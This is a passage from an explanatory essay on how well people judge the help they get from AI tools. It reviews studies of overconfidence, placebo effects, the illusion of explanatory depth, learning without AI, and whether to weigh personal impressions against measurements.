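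The data don't support the claim that AI literacy causes overconfidence, although Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in the Aalto University release that "higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence". The correlation of 0.2 means that self-rated understanding accounts for about 4% of the differences in overestimation. The questionnaire records what people think they know, and someone who rates their knowledge generously may rate their test performance generously too. The unaided group did not fill it in, so nobody can tell whether the correlation has anything to do with using AI.

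Participants who felt they were good with these tools did not score higher or estimate their performance more accurately, so feeling skilled isn't a reason to think one is free of the general tendency to overestimate.

### Help that does not exist

People can believe an AI tool improved their performance even when there was no tool. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports two experiments in which 369 and 100 people solved word puzzles. The researchers told people either that they had no support or that an AI system was adapting the task to them. There was no AI, and the puzzles were equally hard for everyone.

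People who believed they had AI support, though the system was imaginary, expected to do better, and they kept this belief after finishing the puzzles. Like the people in Maier's cord experiment who credited a useless hint, they had a plausible cause available and no evidence that it had had no effect.

People who expected to do better also solved more puzzles. This may be because high expectations improve performance, or because good puzzle-solvers expect to do well. A later experiment, *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do* (2023), offers some support for the first explanation. People who had been told that a fake AI system would perform poorly still responded faster and did better when they thought it was there.

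Believing in a tool can also change how people work. In a 2023 study by Villa and colleagues, people who expected a technology to enhance their thinking took more risks, even though the enhancement was a sham. According to Fernandes and colleagues, people in that study also processed their errors less. If the same holds for real tools, users who trust a tool more may be less likely to notice errors in their work.

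Placebo effects complicate measurement as well as impressions. If Marta works faster because she believes in her chatbot, a timer will record a real gain that the chatbot's output did not produce. She could get the same gain from any tool she believed in, including a cheaper one. But placebo effects can't be the main reason for the overestimates on the law-school problems, because people who knew they had no AI overestimated just as much.

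### Newer models, and whether feedback helps

*Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested newer models by giving 559 people ten LSAT-style problems and an AI chat. One group saw only the model's answers, a second also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third read its full reasoning before they could reveal the answer. The first two groups used GPT-5, and the third used gpt-oss-20b, a smaller open model.

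| What people saw | Score out of 10 | Estimate | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 6.18 | 7.92 | 1.74 |
| **Answer and summary** | 6.11 | 8.07 | 1.96 |
| **Full reasoning first** | 5.46 | 7.91 | 2.44 |

People's estimates of their scores barely correlated with their actual scores (0.07 to 0.10). Their confidence in individual answers was also a poor guide to whether those answers were right. The researchers measured this with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and someone who says 50% every time gets 0.25. The three groups averaged 0.29, 0.30 and 0.34, all worse than if they had said 50% every time.

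The choice of problems explains some of the overestimation. The researchers picked ten problems of which both models solved exactly five, and did not tell the participants. GPT-5 was usually more reliable than that, so a participant who expected eight right answers may have had a sensible view of the model but been given problems on which it did worse than usual. The follow-up also had no unaided group, so it found the overestimation again but can't show that AI caused it.

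People who saw any reasoning found the chat more interesting and exciting, and those who enjoyed it more overestimated their scores more. Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people mistake a pleasant interaction for a good performance. But people rated their enjoyment only after the test, so thinking they had done well may have made them enjoy it more. People who said they planned, monitored and evaluated their own thinking when working with AI also overestimated slightly more, with correlations of 0.15 to 0.18.

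Offering money for accurate estimates did not solve the problem in either study. Payment gives people a reason to think carefully, but no information about which answers were wrong. Feedback could supply that information, but the closest experiment with an AI tool gave people feedback about their use of the tool instead. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, had 704 people practise fractions, most with an AI assistant that gave full answers only on request. Between exercises, some of them saw a message about how much help they had asked for and what that meant for their skills.

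The message roughly halved the odds that people asked for a full answer and improved their results on a later test without AI. It did not make them significantly better at predicting their scores or at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. People can evidently change how they use a tool without getting better at judging how well they are doing.

Feedback on the estimates themselves might work better. Koriat's learners, who were tested after every round, got better at predicting which words they would remember, but not at predicting how many. They were memorising words without AI, so the result may not carry over to someone like Marta. To find out, she could write down how many figures in each summary she expects to be right, then have a colleague check them against the source. After several summaries, she could see whether her guesses had improved.

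## Judging whether one has understood or learned

Marta's colleague could confirm every figure in her summary without finding out whether she understands the consultation document. Suppose the document proposes a new levy on landlords. The chatbot explained clearly how the levy would work, and Marta feels that she understands it. Then an official phones to ask why the levy would cost small landlords more than large ones, and she can't get beyond her first sentence.

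### Rating, explaining and rating again

In 2002 the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil named this experience the illusion of explanatory depth. It means believing that one understands how something works better than one can explain it. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a later study of the illusion, describes how Rozenblit and Keil taught people to rate their understanding on a seven-point scale, using examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. People then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as zippers and can openers, and wrote step-by-step explanations of four of them. They also tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People rated their understanding lower after trying to explain.

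Meyers, Gretton and colleagues (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found a modest drop. They had 240 people rate six devices, explain one of them and rate all six again. Ratings of the explained device fell, with a test statistic of t = 4.62. Dividing this by the square root of the number of people gives the size of the drop in standard deviations:

4.62 ÷ √240 ≈ 0.30

The average drop was about 0.3 times the spread in how much people's ratings changed, so a lot of people probably didn't lower their rating at all. Some of the drop may also have come from asking twice, because people tend to rate themselves higher the first time even if nothing happens in between. Meyers and colleagues therefore ran two more experiments with a control group that copied out a text instead of explaining anything. In all three experiments, explaining one thing lowered people's ratings of things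 they had not explained. For example, after trying to explain a zipper, people rated their knowledge of how snow forms lower than before.

A lower rating after an attempt to explain therefore partly reflects a general loss of confidence. If Marta fails to explain the levy, she may start to doubt things she does understand. Her attempted explanation is more informative than her second rating, because she can check the explanation against the document.

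Rozenblit and Keil found a smaller drop for facts such as national capitals, for the plots of films and for procedures such as cooking pasta. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures. So the illusion isn't just general overconfidence. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn't matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it again for devices in three studies with 607 people. According to the original paper, as quoted on the blog Skeptophilia, the drop was smaller but still significant when people knew beforehand that they would be tested.

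Rozenblit and Keil offered several reasons for the illusion. People notice a device's visible parts and overlook the hidden ones, and they mistake knowing what it does for knowing how it works. Someone asked to name a capital knows at once whether an answer comes to mind, but an explanation has no obvious end, so a shallow one can feel complete. People also seldom have to explain a mechanism in full, so they seldom discover that they can't. They can work out a lot by looking at a device in front of them, and may mistake this for what they already know.

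A chatbot's explanation could encourage the same mistakes. If it tells Marta that the levy discourages landlords from leaving homes empty, she learns what the levy is for but not who pays how much. Being able to repeat the explanation would still feel like understanding, because she can read a fluent answer without supplying the missing steps herself.

### Knowledge that is only a search away

People may mistake what they can look up for what they know, just as they may with what they can see. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) tested this in nine experiments in *Searching for Explanations*. After looking up explanations online, such as how a zipper works, people rated their ability to explain unrelated things higher than people who had not searched. Because the topics were unrelated, the searches gave them no good reason to feel better informed.

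The difference remained when both groups spent the same time on the same content, and it appeared even when the search turned up nothing useful. Searchers might have taken the question to mean "How well could you explain this with the internet?" To test this, Fisher and colleagues told people that better explanations go with more brain activity, and asked how active their own brains would be while they answered. The searchers expected more activity than the other group did, which suggests they thought the knowledge was in their heads.

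Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, replicated the effect in four experiments. People who had searched for explanations rated their ability to explain higher than did people who had read the same explanations without searching. These comparisons show that searching raises confidence, but they don't measure how far that confidence exceeds what people could explain.

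The effect of chatbots is less clear. People might feel that the knowledge is less their own because they didn't have to search for it, but chatbots also give them a finished explanation, and *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* suggests that people are especially likely to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, an essay, predicts that such illusions will grow as search engines and AI make outside information easier to get.

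*Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search on Depth of Learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven experiments with 10,462 people. Participants learned about a topic, such as planting a vegetable garden, from a language model's summary or from ordinary web links, and then wrote advice for someone else. Those who had used the summaries wrote sparser and less original advice, which recipients were less likely to adopt. They also reported having learned less deeply, so the difference in how much people felt they had learned matched the difference in their advice. Both groups may still have overestimated their knowledge, but the result counts against the idea that a ready-made answer always leaves people feeling better informed than a search would.

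### Understanding the tool is a separate matter

Marta has become good at using the chatbot, which may add to her feeling that she understands things. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that "How does this work?" can be two different questions. Someone who asks it while pairing a phone with a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. When people judge whether they understand a mechanism, they may instead answer the easier question of whether they can operate the device.

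Getting a good summary out of a chatbot is a procedure, and people judge their grasp of procedures fairly well because they can see whether they worked. But Marta can get a good summary without knowing how a language model produces it, and neither that skill nor that knowledge would help her answer the official's question about small landlords. If she were asked in a survey whether AI had improved her understanding, she might say yes because she had become better at writing prompts.

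### Practice with help, performance without it

The clearest way to find out whether people have learned something with an AI tool is to test them without it. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2025) reports an experiment that did this with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Some students practised mathematics with an ordinary chat interface to GPT-4, some with a version designed to give hints instead of answers, and some without AI. All then took an exam without AI.

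During practice, students with the ordinary chat scored 48% better than those without AI, and students with the hint-giving version scored 127% better. In the exam, the ordinary-chat group did 17% worse than the group that had never had AI, and the hint-giving group did about the same as the group without AI. Yet students with the ordinary chat didn't think they had learned less, and those with the hint-giving version thought they had done better in the exam than they would have without it.

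Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found a similar gap between feeling and performance in the board game Othello, but no loss of performance on average. They gave 111 people a late-game position and an assistant running GPT-5.5. The assistant always had access to the best next move and would reveal it if asked. Another 100 people played the same position alone. Both groups then played two similar positions without help. A player's score was their number of discs at the end, out of 64.

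People with the assistant finished the first game with 27.3 discs on average, compared with 21.5 for those without it. In the unaided games, their lead shrank to a quarter of a disc, which could easily be chance. Yet people who had earlier had the assistant rated their success in those games at 2.95 out of seven on average, compared with 2.51 for the others. That is a lead of 0.32 standard deviations in self-rated success, compared with 0.08 in discs. Earlier help seems to have raised people's ratings without making them less informative about who had played well, since ratings and discs correlated about equally in both groups (0.41 and 0.43).

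Among the 97 people with the assistant who finished every game, those who did better with it tended to do worse without it (a correlation of −0.31). Anyone who judged how much they had learned by how well the assisted game went would have been using a cue that pointed the wrong way. How people talked to the assistant may explain part of this:

| Share of a person's messages that | Correlation with discs, assisted | Correlation with discs, unaided |
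|---|---|---|
| **Asked for a move** | +0.38 | −0.22 |
| **Described their own thinking** | −0.05 | +0.36 |

Li and colleagues did not tell anyone how to use the assistant, so these correlations don't establish that asking for moves prevents learning. People who study the board closely may both describe their thinking more and learn more. Adjusting for skill measured before the assistant was available made little difference, but those measures barely predicted unaided play even in the group without AI. People who often asked for moves did not do reliably worse than people who had never had AI. Only people who described their thinking in at least 40% of their messages clearly differed from the group without AI, finishing with about 1.8 more discs per game.

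This result is milder than the one in Turkey, perhaps because the players missed only one game of practice. It still shows how quickly an unaided attempt can correct an impression. One player's first message was "where?!", and the next four were all "now?". The player won the assisted game with 33 discs after a 68-second conversation and rated their success six out of seven. After averaging 24 discs in the unaided games, they rated their success one. Li and colleagues chose this case because it was extreme, but Marta would learn something similar from trying to explain the levy without the chatbot.

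### When better help feels worse

Another Othello player lost the assisted game badly, with 19 discs, and then averaged 36 without help, the joint highest unaided score. This player called the assistant "not helpful" because it kept telling them to think about the opponent's options when they wanted to know the best move. The complaint was fair about that game, but it was a poor guide to how much the player had learned if the assistant's hints improved their later games. One of the others with the same score strongly agreed that the assistant had matched their intent.

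A randomised experiment gives better evidence of this mismatch. In *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026) had 297 people write two workplace briefs with GPT-5.3. For the first brief, about half used panels that made them plan their message, audience and content before the AI wrote a draft. An AI judge scored briefs written with the panels 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale, and human raters who read a sample put the difference at 0.44. A similar advantage remained in the second brief, when nobody had the panels. But people who had used the panels rated the AI 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale, felt less in control and found the work more demanding.

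They may have been right. People with the panels spent an average of 28 minutes on the first brief, compared with 16 for the others, and their briefs received only slightly higher scores from the AI judge. Each person had used only one version of the tool when they rated it, so nobody could compare the two. A low rating is good evidence that planning was hard work, but weak evidence about whether it improved the brief.

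The only unaided test came about three days later, when Kewenig and colleagues asked people what their briefs had been about. Roughly half responded. When asked about the first brief, 65% of respondents who had used the panels could name a topic they had written about, compared with 46% of those who had used the ordinary chat. The size of the benefit is very uncertain, and remembering a topic is much less than understanding it. Still, more than half of the respondents who had used the ordinary chat failed a very easy test, and they are unlikely to have been able to explain their own recommendations.

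In a smaller study, *Can AI Guide Testing Without Generating Tests?* (Fang, Asoulin-Handelman and colleagues, 2026), 18 students wrote tests for two Java programs. Ten used general AI assistants such as ChatGPT, which could write the tests for them. Eight used a tutor that pointed out what they had not yet tested but wouldn't write any code. Students rated the general assistants 4.7 out of five for helpfulness and the tutor 3.3. But the general assistants did not significantly improve how much of the programs' behaviour the tests covered or how many planted faults they detected.

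The students may still have been right. With so few people, the study could easily have missed a real difference, and on average the students with general assistants scored higher on these measures. On the second program, they also spent 9 minutes working on the tests themselves, compared with 27 for those with the tutor. If "helpful" meant getting the tests finished, their high ratings were reasonable. There was no unaided test, so nobody knows which group learned more, and neither group reported knowing more about testing than before. Three of the ten rated their assistant high for helpfulness but low on whether they would recommend it to future students. They may have distinguished help with an assignment from help with learning.

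*Measuring Actual Learning Versus Feeling of Learning in Response to Being Actively Engaged in the Classroom* (Deslauriers et al., 2019) suggests why learners find it hard to make that distinction by feel. Harvard physics students either heard a polished lecture or worked through the same material in small groups, then switched methods for a second topic. They scored about half a standard deviation higher on a test after the group work, but felt they had learned more from the lecture.

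A good lecturer's reasoning is easy to follow, and students can mistake that ease for their own ability to reason in the same way. Students who have to solve the problem themselves get stuck and notice what they don't know. Beginners also have little experience in judging whether they are struggling because they are learning or because the teaching is bad. A chatbot that clearly explains the levy to Marta is like the lecturer. Asking her to work out what a small landlord would pay would probably annoy her, but it would be more useful practice for the phone call.

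But she can't correct her impression by assuming that harder is better, because some difficulties, such as a confusing screen or a badly worded hint, teach nothing. Kewenig and colleagues describe an experiment in which people practised writing cover letters with an AI tool that showed them good examples. They put in less effort during practice, yet wrote better letters in later unaided tests than people who had used web search or received feedback from human editors. So neither ease nor effort reliably shows whether someone has learned. The wider evidence on AI and learning is mixed, and Kewenig and colleagues consider any general verdict premature. They mention a study of records from a large American university that found no significant effect of ChatGPT's arrival on grades.

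### If the tool is always at hand

Someone could reply that if Marta can ask a chatbot about the levy whenever she needs to, it may not matter that she can't explain it alone. *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, provides a basis for this reply. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address there. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto that memory plays for other people, so he already believes that the museum is at that address before he looks.

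Clark and Chalmers don't extend this to everything a person could look up. Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds there without a second thought. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, though they are less sure that this last condition is necessary. A chatbot on Marta's phone is about as available and easy to consult as a notebook. But Otto can reasonably trust entries that he chose to write, while Marta has never considered the chatbot's answer about small landlords before, and accepting it without a second thought would be automation bias.

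Unlike Otto's notebook, a chatbot can answer new questions. That makes it a better substitute for understanding, but Marta still has to know which question to ask and recognise when an answer doesn't fit the rest of the document.

The idea that the internet is part of a person's extended mind doesn't justify the higher ratings in the search experiments either. People in both groups could presumably use the internet in daily life, so if they had counted it as part of their knowledge, both groups should have rated themselves higher. The searchers also expected more activity in their own brains, and access to the internet would not explain that.

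The reply is more convincing if it makes no claim about where the mind ends. Keil (2010) suggests in *The Feasibility of Folk Science* that scientists' understanding may have gaps much like everyone else's, and that science works because scientists learn to make good use of what others understand. By the same reasoning, Marta can rely on things she doesn't understand, as long as she knows which ones she has taken on trust so that she can ask someone else about them. Overestimating her own understanding makes it harder to know which ones those are.

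The reply works for much of her work. If she needs the date the levy would start, or a summary of a tax document she will never use again, it matters little whether she could manage without the chatbot, as long as it is available and someone can check the result. The reply fails when she has to answer questions on the phone or sit an exam. Fisher gives the example of a flight without Wi-Fi, where people discover that they don't themselves know much of what they can usually look up.

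It also fails when Marta has to judge the chatbot's answers. In Palod and colleagues' study, people did this much better when they already knew the solution. If she relies on the chatbot instead of understanding the material herself, she loses much of her ability to check its answers. Students will also need to understand this year's mathematics to follow next year's, even if they are allowed to use AI for both.

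## The argument for judging by instruments alone

Marta now has reasons to doubt most of her impressions of the chatbot, and the simplest response would be to stop consulting them. She could judge it by instruments and renew or cancel her subscription on the results alone. The argument for this policy, instrument-only judgement, goes as follows:

1. Users' impressions of how much a tool helps are unreliable.
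2. Users cannot tell from the inside which of their impressions are sound.
3. Instruments are more accurate.
4. Adding an unreliable source to a more accurate one makes the verdict worse.
5. Therefore users should give their impressions no weight.

Becker and colleagues at METR stop short of this conclusion. They recommend field experiments over "relying solely on expert forecasts or developer surveys", which still allows surveys as one source among several. Concluding that surveys deserve no weight at all requires stronger premises than their trial can supply.

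### Evidence about one's own reliability

In *Contemporary Theories of Knowledge* (1986), the philosopher John Pollock distinguishes two ways of losing a reason for a belief. Suppose a wall looks red to you. If the painter tells you it is white, you have a reason to think it isn't red, which Pollock calls a rebutting defeater. If you learn that red lamps are shining on the wall, you have an undercutting defeater, which gives you a reason to stop relying on a source of evidence but no reason to think that what it indicates is false. The wall may well be red, but it would look red under those lamps whatever its colour, so you can't tell by looking.

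METR found that people can feel faster while working more slowly. This gives Marta a reason to distrust her sense of speed, but it isn't evidence that her chatbot slows her down. If she knew that people doing her kind of work usually overestimate how much AI speeds them up, she would have a reason to lower her own estimate. She can't assume this, because the programmers in the Copilot trial underestimated their speedup.

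David Christensen discusses a related kind of evidence in *Higher-Order Evidence* (2010). In his example, a trainee doctor diagnoses a patient and prescribes a drug, and a nurse then points out that the doctor has been awake for 36 hours. The nurse has said nothing about the patient, yet the doctor should become less confident in the diagnosis, knowing how often tired people make mistakes. Christensen argues that the doctor must to some extent set the original reasoning aside. He concedes that a doctor who happened to reason perfectly will then be less sure of a conclusion that the symptoms fully support.

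The doctor can't remove the doubt by rechecking the reasoning while still exhausted, because a tired person may be convinced by the same bad argument again. Marta is in a similar position if she thinks back over her afternoon and it still seems to have gone quickly. This is the best support for the claim that users can't tell by introspection which of their impressions are sound.

But how much confidence the doctor should lose depends on how much fatigue worsens diagnoses. If 36 hours without sleep raises the rate of wrong diagnoses from 5% to 8%, the diagnosis is still good evidence. The doctor should ignore it completely only if tired doctors do no better than guessing. Similarly, finding that impressions are sometimes badly wrong is a reason to give them less weight, but ignoring them completely would require evidence that they carry no information.

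### Doubts about introspection itself

Marta's sense that editing a draft is less tiring than writing one seemed more reliable than her estimate of the time saved, because she can tell by introspection how tired she feels. In *The Unreliability of Naive Introspection* (2007), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that people are also bad at judging their own current experience, even when they reflect calmly and carefully. If he is right, the argument for instruments extends to every kind of impression.

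One of Schwitzgebel's examples is vision. Most people he asks think they see a wide area of their desk sharply at any moment. They can test this by staring at a fixed point and slowly bringing a playing card in from the side at arm's length. The card has to come surprisingly close to the centre before they can read it, because people see fine detail only in an area about the size of a thumbnail at that distance. Schwitzgebel grants that the card tests eyesight and not experience. But when he had people attend to the edges of their vision, most decided they had been wrong about their experience too.

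He also describes a 2002 summer seminar at which professional philosophers of mind spent a week discussing whether thinking has an experience of its own, beyond mental images and feelings. At the end, 17 said it does and eight disagreed. Unless their minds differ enormously, some of them were wrong about what they themselves were experiencing.

Schwitzgebel suspects that people are confident about their inner lives because nobody ever shows them that they are wrong. For the same reason, someone who has used a chatbot for a year without ever timing their work could be confident that the chatbot helps.

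His critics mostly accept that introspection makes mistakes, but deny that these mistakes justify such general doubt. Spener (2015), in *Calibrating Introspection*, calls wholesale rejection of it "not credible" and recommends moderate scepticism. She had earlier argued that people introspect well when a practical skill depends on it. One of her examples, which Schwitzgebel (2013) recounts in *What are you noticing when you adjust*, is focusing binoculars, which seems to require knowing how blurred things look. People can tell when a bird is in focus, but Schwitzgebel asks whether they are attending to their experience or just to the bird.

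Smithies, in *On the Unreliability of Introspection*, concedes much of the unreliability but rejects the large consequences Schwitzgebel draws from it, and Bayne, in *Introspective Insecurity*, argues that the case for pessimism falls short. *Introspection, Seriously* discusses the more modest claim that introspection is at least minimally reliable, meaning that a person who reports an experience is more likely to be having it than one who doesn't. Even reports that meet only this low standard carry some information. Morales, in *Introspection Is Signal Detection*, models introspection on perception, where people judge strong signals more reliably than weak ones. On this view, Marta could trust her report of being exhausted more than her report of being very slightly less bored than usual.

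Schwitzgebel grants that people are rarely far wrong about a vivid pain or the look of a bright red object. In his *Reply to Kriegel, Smithies, and Spener* (2013), he calls himself a "despairing and conflicted friend" of introspection. Most of his examples concern fine details of experience, such as whether joy has a location in the body, and Marta doesn't need to know that to notice she is bored.

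One of his doubts does apply to Marta. He thinks people have a poor sense of what generally brings them pleasure, and asks whether they really feel bad while washing the dishes. When Marta says "this is tedious," she is describing the present moment. "The chatbot makes my job more pleasant" sums up months of moments that she mostly doesn't remember, so she could easily be wrong about that even if she is right that a task is tedious.

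### Formulas against experts

The best evidence that people should let a more accurate method overrule their judgement comes from research on prediction. In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions, such as who would succeed in training or commit another crime, with those of simple statistical formulas. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the experts or better.

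Later reviews of many more studies reached the same conclusion. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, looked at 136 studies and found the formula "almost invariably equal to or superior to" human judgement. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on how they analysed the data, formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and experts in 6% to 16%, with the two about equal in the rest.

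These studies compare human judgement with a formula, but the argument for instruments also needs a comparison between a formula alone and a formula combined with human judgement. Dawes, Faust and Meehl describe one in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989). A formula based on test results correctly identified 83% of new cases when diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction. Inexperienced clinicians working from the same results got 63% right, and experienced ones 58%. When clinicians also saw the formula's conclusion and could use it however they liked, the inexperienced group rose to 68% and the experienced group to 75%. Seeing the conclusion helped both groups, but both would have been more accurate if they had always followed it.

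Meehl recognised an exception. If a formula gives a 90% chance that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and you then learn that he has just broken his leg, you should ignore the formula. Overruling it makes sense here because the fact is easy to check, has an obvious and very large effect on the outcome, and is too rare for the formula to have taken into account. Experts who overrule formulas usually do worse because they treat too many cases as exceptions of this kind.

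Marta can apply the same test. Suppose her records show that the chatbot saves 20 minutes on a typical summary, but today she would first have to black out 200 names by hand. That gives her a good reason to expect no saving this time. A vague sense that the document doesn't suit the chatbot would not justify setting her records aside.

The research compares ways of combining information, however, so it supports instruments less than it first seems to. Grove and Meehl's examples of possible inputs to a formula include interviewers' ratings and people's self-descriptions, which are human impressions. In a 1972 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn, pathologists examined tissue from patients with Hodgkin's disease. Their overall ratings of severity did not predict how long the patients lived, but a formula that used their ratings of individual features had some success. The pathologists had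 seen something useful but combined it badly, and discarding all their ratings would have lost it.

Researchers had also checked these formulas against known outcomes. Marta has no such check if she times only the summaries she writes with the chatbot. The claim that instruments are more accurate holds for those that measure the thing in question and have a record of getting it right.

### Whether a group's error is yours

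METR's programmers misjudged the effect of AI by 39 percentage points on average, but this doesn't mean that each of them did. Becker and colleagues estimate that some of the 16 were faster with AI. If any of those programmers also felt faster, they were right about the direction. With only about 15 tasks each, the individual estimates are too uncertain to identify which programmers were faster.

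A group's average error therefore doesn't establish how reliable any one member is, but it is still the best place for Marta to start if she knows nothing else about her own accuracy. She may feel more careful than most people, but that is another impression, and in the study of law-school problems, people who rated their understanding of AI highly overestimated their scores slightly more than others did. Comparing her estimates with measurements for a handful of summaries would give her better evidence of whether she is an exception.

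### Biased impressions that carry information

The claim that impressions are unreliable conflates bias with resolution. Ana's estimates were 30 minutes too high on every task, yet they ranked the tasks perfectly. If real impressions are like hers, someone who ignores them loses useful information.

METR's trial seems at first to show that they are. The programmers' forecasts of how long tasks would take with AI correlated with the actual times at 0.64, and their forecasts for tasks without AI at 0.59. But these figures measure how well the programmers could tell long tasks from short ones. Someone can do that very well and have no idea which tasks AI will speed up, as in this invented example:

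| Task | Forecast without AI | Forecast with AI | Actual without AI | Actual with AI | Forecast saving | Actual saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 30 min | 20 min | 30 min | 35 min | 10 min | −5 min |
| Medium | 60 min | 45 min | 60 min | 70 min | 15 min | −10 min |
| Large | 120 min | 90 min | 120 min | 145 min | 30 min | −25 min |

Both sets of time forecasts correlate with the actual times at above 0.99, but the forecast savings correlate with the actual savings at −1, so the programmer would do best to use AI on the tasks where it seemed least promising. The time forecasts correlate so well because the differences in length between tasks are much larger than the effect of AI. Those differences cancel out when one time is subtracted from the other to calculate the savings.

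Nobody can calculate the correlation for savings in METR's trial, because each programmer did each task only once, either with AI allowed or without. Two main findings suggest that the programmers had some sense of where AI helped. AI slowed them less on tasks where they had forecast larger savings, and they reported getting the most help on unfamiliar work, which agrees with the measured times. One programmer thought that a first attempt at Git hooks (scripts that run automatically at certain points in a programmer's work) would have taken three hours longer without AI.

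By Nisbett and Wilson's test, these reports are poor evidence of self-knowledge, because a stranger could have guessed that AI helps most with things people don't know. The programmers were probably right, but they may not have learned this from their own experience.

### When ratings follow performance

Two experiments from 2026 give better evidence that experience can inform impressions. In *Must AI Spell It Out?*, Das, Demberg and Feit (2026) had 114 people watch a grid of numbers describing four drones and click on any number that became critical. A short briefing before each scene warned them of some of the coming problems. During the scene, a voice assistant announced problems but didn't have time to mention them all.

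One version of the assistant described problems in full, in the order they arose, until it ran out of time. The other gave shorter alerts about problems the person already expected, such as "battery low" without the drone's number, and used the time saved to announce problems the briefing had left out. Each person worked with only one version and didn't know another existed. Nobody received a score or any other feedback.

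People with the selective assistant caught 85.8% of the problems, compared with 78.5% for people with the other assistant. They also rated their assistant helpful in 92.9% of scenes, compared with 83.8%. Ratings of the selective assistant stayed steady over the 20 scenes, while ratings of the other fell. So people rated the more helpful assistant higher, even though they saw no results and had nothing to compare it with. They could probably hear some of the difference, because the less useful assistant often repeated what they already knew and just beeped when it ran out of time.

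General judgements of the assistants were less informative. People's ratings of competence and trust did not reliably differ between the two versions. Those who thought that AI tools are good communicators rated their own assistant as more competent, averaging 5.71 compared with 4.95. So people judged a scene they had just finished partly by what had happened in it, but their overall judgement seems to have depended more on opinions they already held.

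*Sensing What Surveys Miss* (Liu, Karoui and colleagues, 2026) reports the other experiment, in which 32 people answered general-knowledge questions while sensors recorded their skin's electrical activity and their mouse movements. A program used these signals to decide when to offer an explanation from a language model. Everyone answered one block of 20 questions in each of three settings: the program offered help when the person seemed to be struggling, at random, or at moments chosen not to match the person's state.

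| When the program offered help | Correct answers | Rating of own performance | Rating of efficiency | Rating of effort | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When the person seemed to struggle | 62% | 3.38 | 3.91 | 2.66 | 17.7 |
| At random | 55% | 2.78 | 3.67 | 3.19 | 14.6 |
| At mismatched moments | 51% | 2.75 | 3.52 | 3.22 | 18.4 |

People rated their own performance and the system's efficiency highest in the setting where they got the most answers right and lowest where they got the fewest right, although the two lower performance ratings are practically the same. With only three settings, any one rating would match the order of accuracy by chance one time in six.

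People were quickest when help came at random, yet they rated that setting less efficient than the one where help came when they were struggling. The differences in time could easily be due to chance, so this only hints that the ratings don't track speed. But the efficiency scale included a choice between "slow" and "fast", and the ratings fit people's reports of effort better than the time they took. People may again have mistaken easier work for faster work, while being right about which setting helped them most.

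Both teams report averages, so their results can't show whether an individual who gave a high rating had received more help. Neither experiment included a group that did the same work without assistance, so the ratings can't show whether people knew how much better off they were with help than without it. The ratings do show that impressions can distinguish better help from worse, which refutes the claim that impressions carry no information.

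### When a worse source improves the verdict

If impressions carry some information, adding them to a measurement doesn't have to make the verdict worse. Suppose Marta's timing records typically miss the true saving by 10 minutes and her impression typically misses it by 15. Assume also that the two errors are unrelated and that the records are right on average. If she takes the midpoint of the two estimates, her typical error is

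√(10² + 15²) ÷ 2 ≈ 9.0 minutes

The midpoint is more accurate than the records alone, even though the impression is the less accurate source. If her impression typically misses by 30 minutes, the error becomes

√(10² + 30²) ÷ 2 ≈ 15.8 minutes

Now she would do better to ignore the impression than to give it equal weight. In general, taking the midpoint makes the estimate worse when the impression's typical error is more than √3, or about 1.7, times that of the instrument. But she could also move only a tenth of the way from the records towards her impression, and then even the bad impression would help slightly:

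√((0.9 × 10)² + (0.1 × 30)²) ≈ 9.5 minutes

So the premise that an unreliable source makes the verdict worse is false as a general rule. It holds when people give the source too much weight, as did the clinicians who saw the formula's conclusion and were still less accurate than the formula. Marta would have to know roughly how bad her impression is and give it only a tenth of the weight, even though it feels like the more direct evidence. If she can't do that, she will get closer to the truth by giving it no weight. This is a much better argument for judging by instruments alone than the original premise, because it depends only on how people weigh their impressions and doesn't require those impressions to be worthless.

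### Acting against an impression

Marta may not be able to disregard her impression just by deciding to. Schwitzgebel mentions the textbook illusion in which one line keeps looking longer than another, even to someone who knows it isn't. People also kept believing that large print helps memory after they were corrected.

Beliefs about one's own performance can also outlast the evidence for them. Ross, Lepper and Hubbard (1975) asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and gave them false scores unrelated to their answers. The researchers then told them the scores were false. People who had received high scores still rated their own ability higher than people who had received low scores rated theirs. When the researchers also explained that such impressions tend to persist, the effect generally disappeared.

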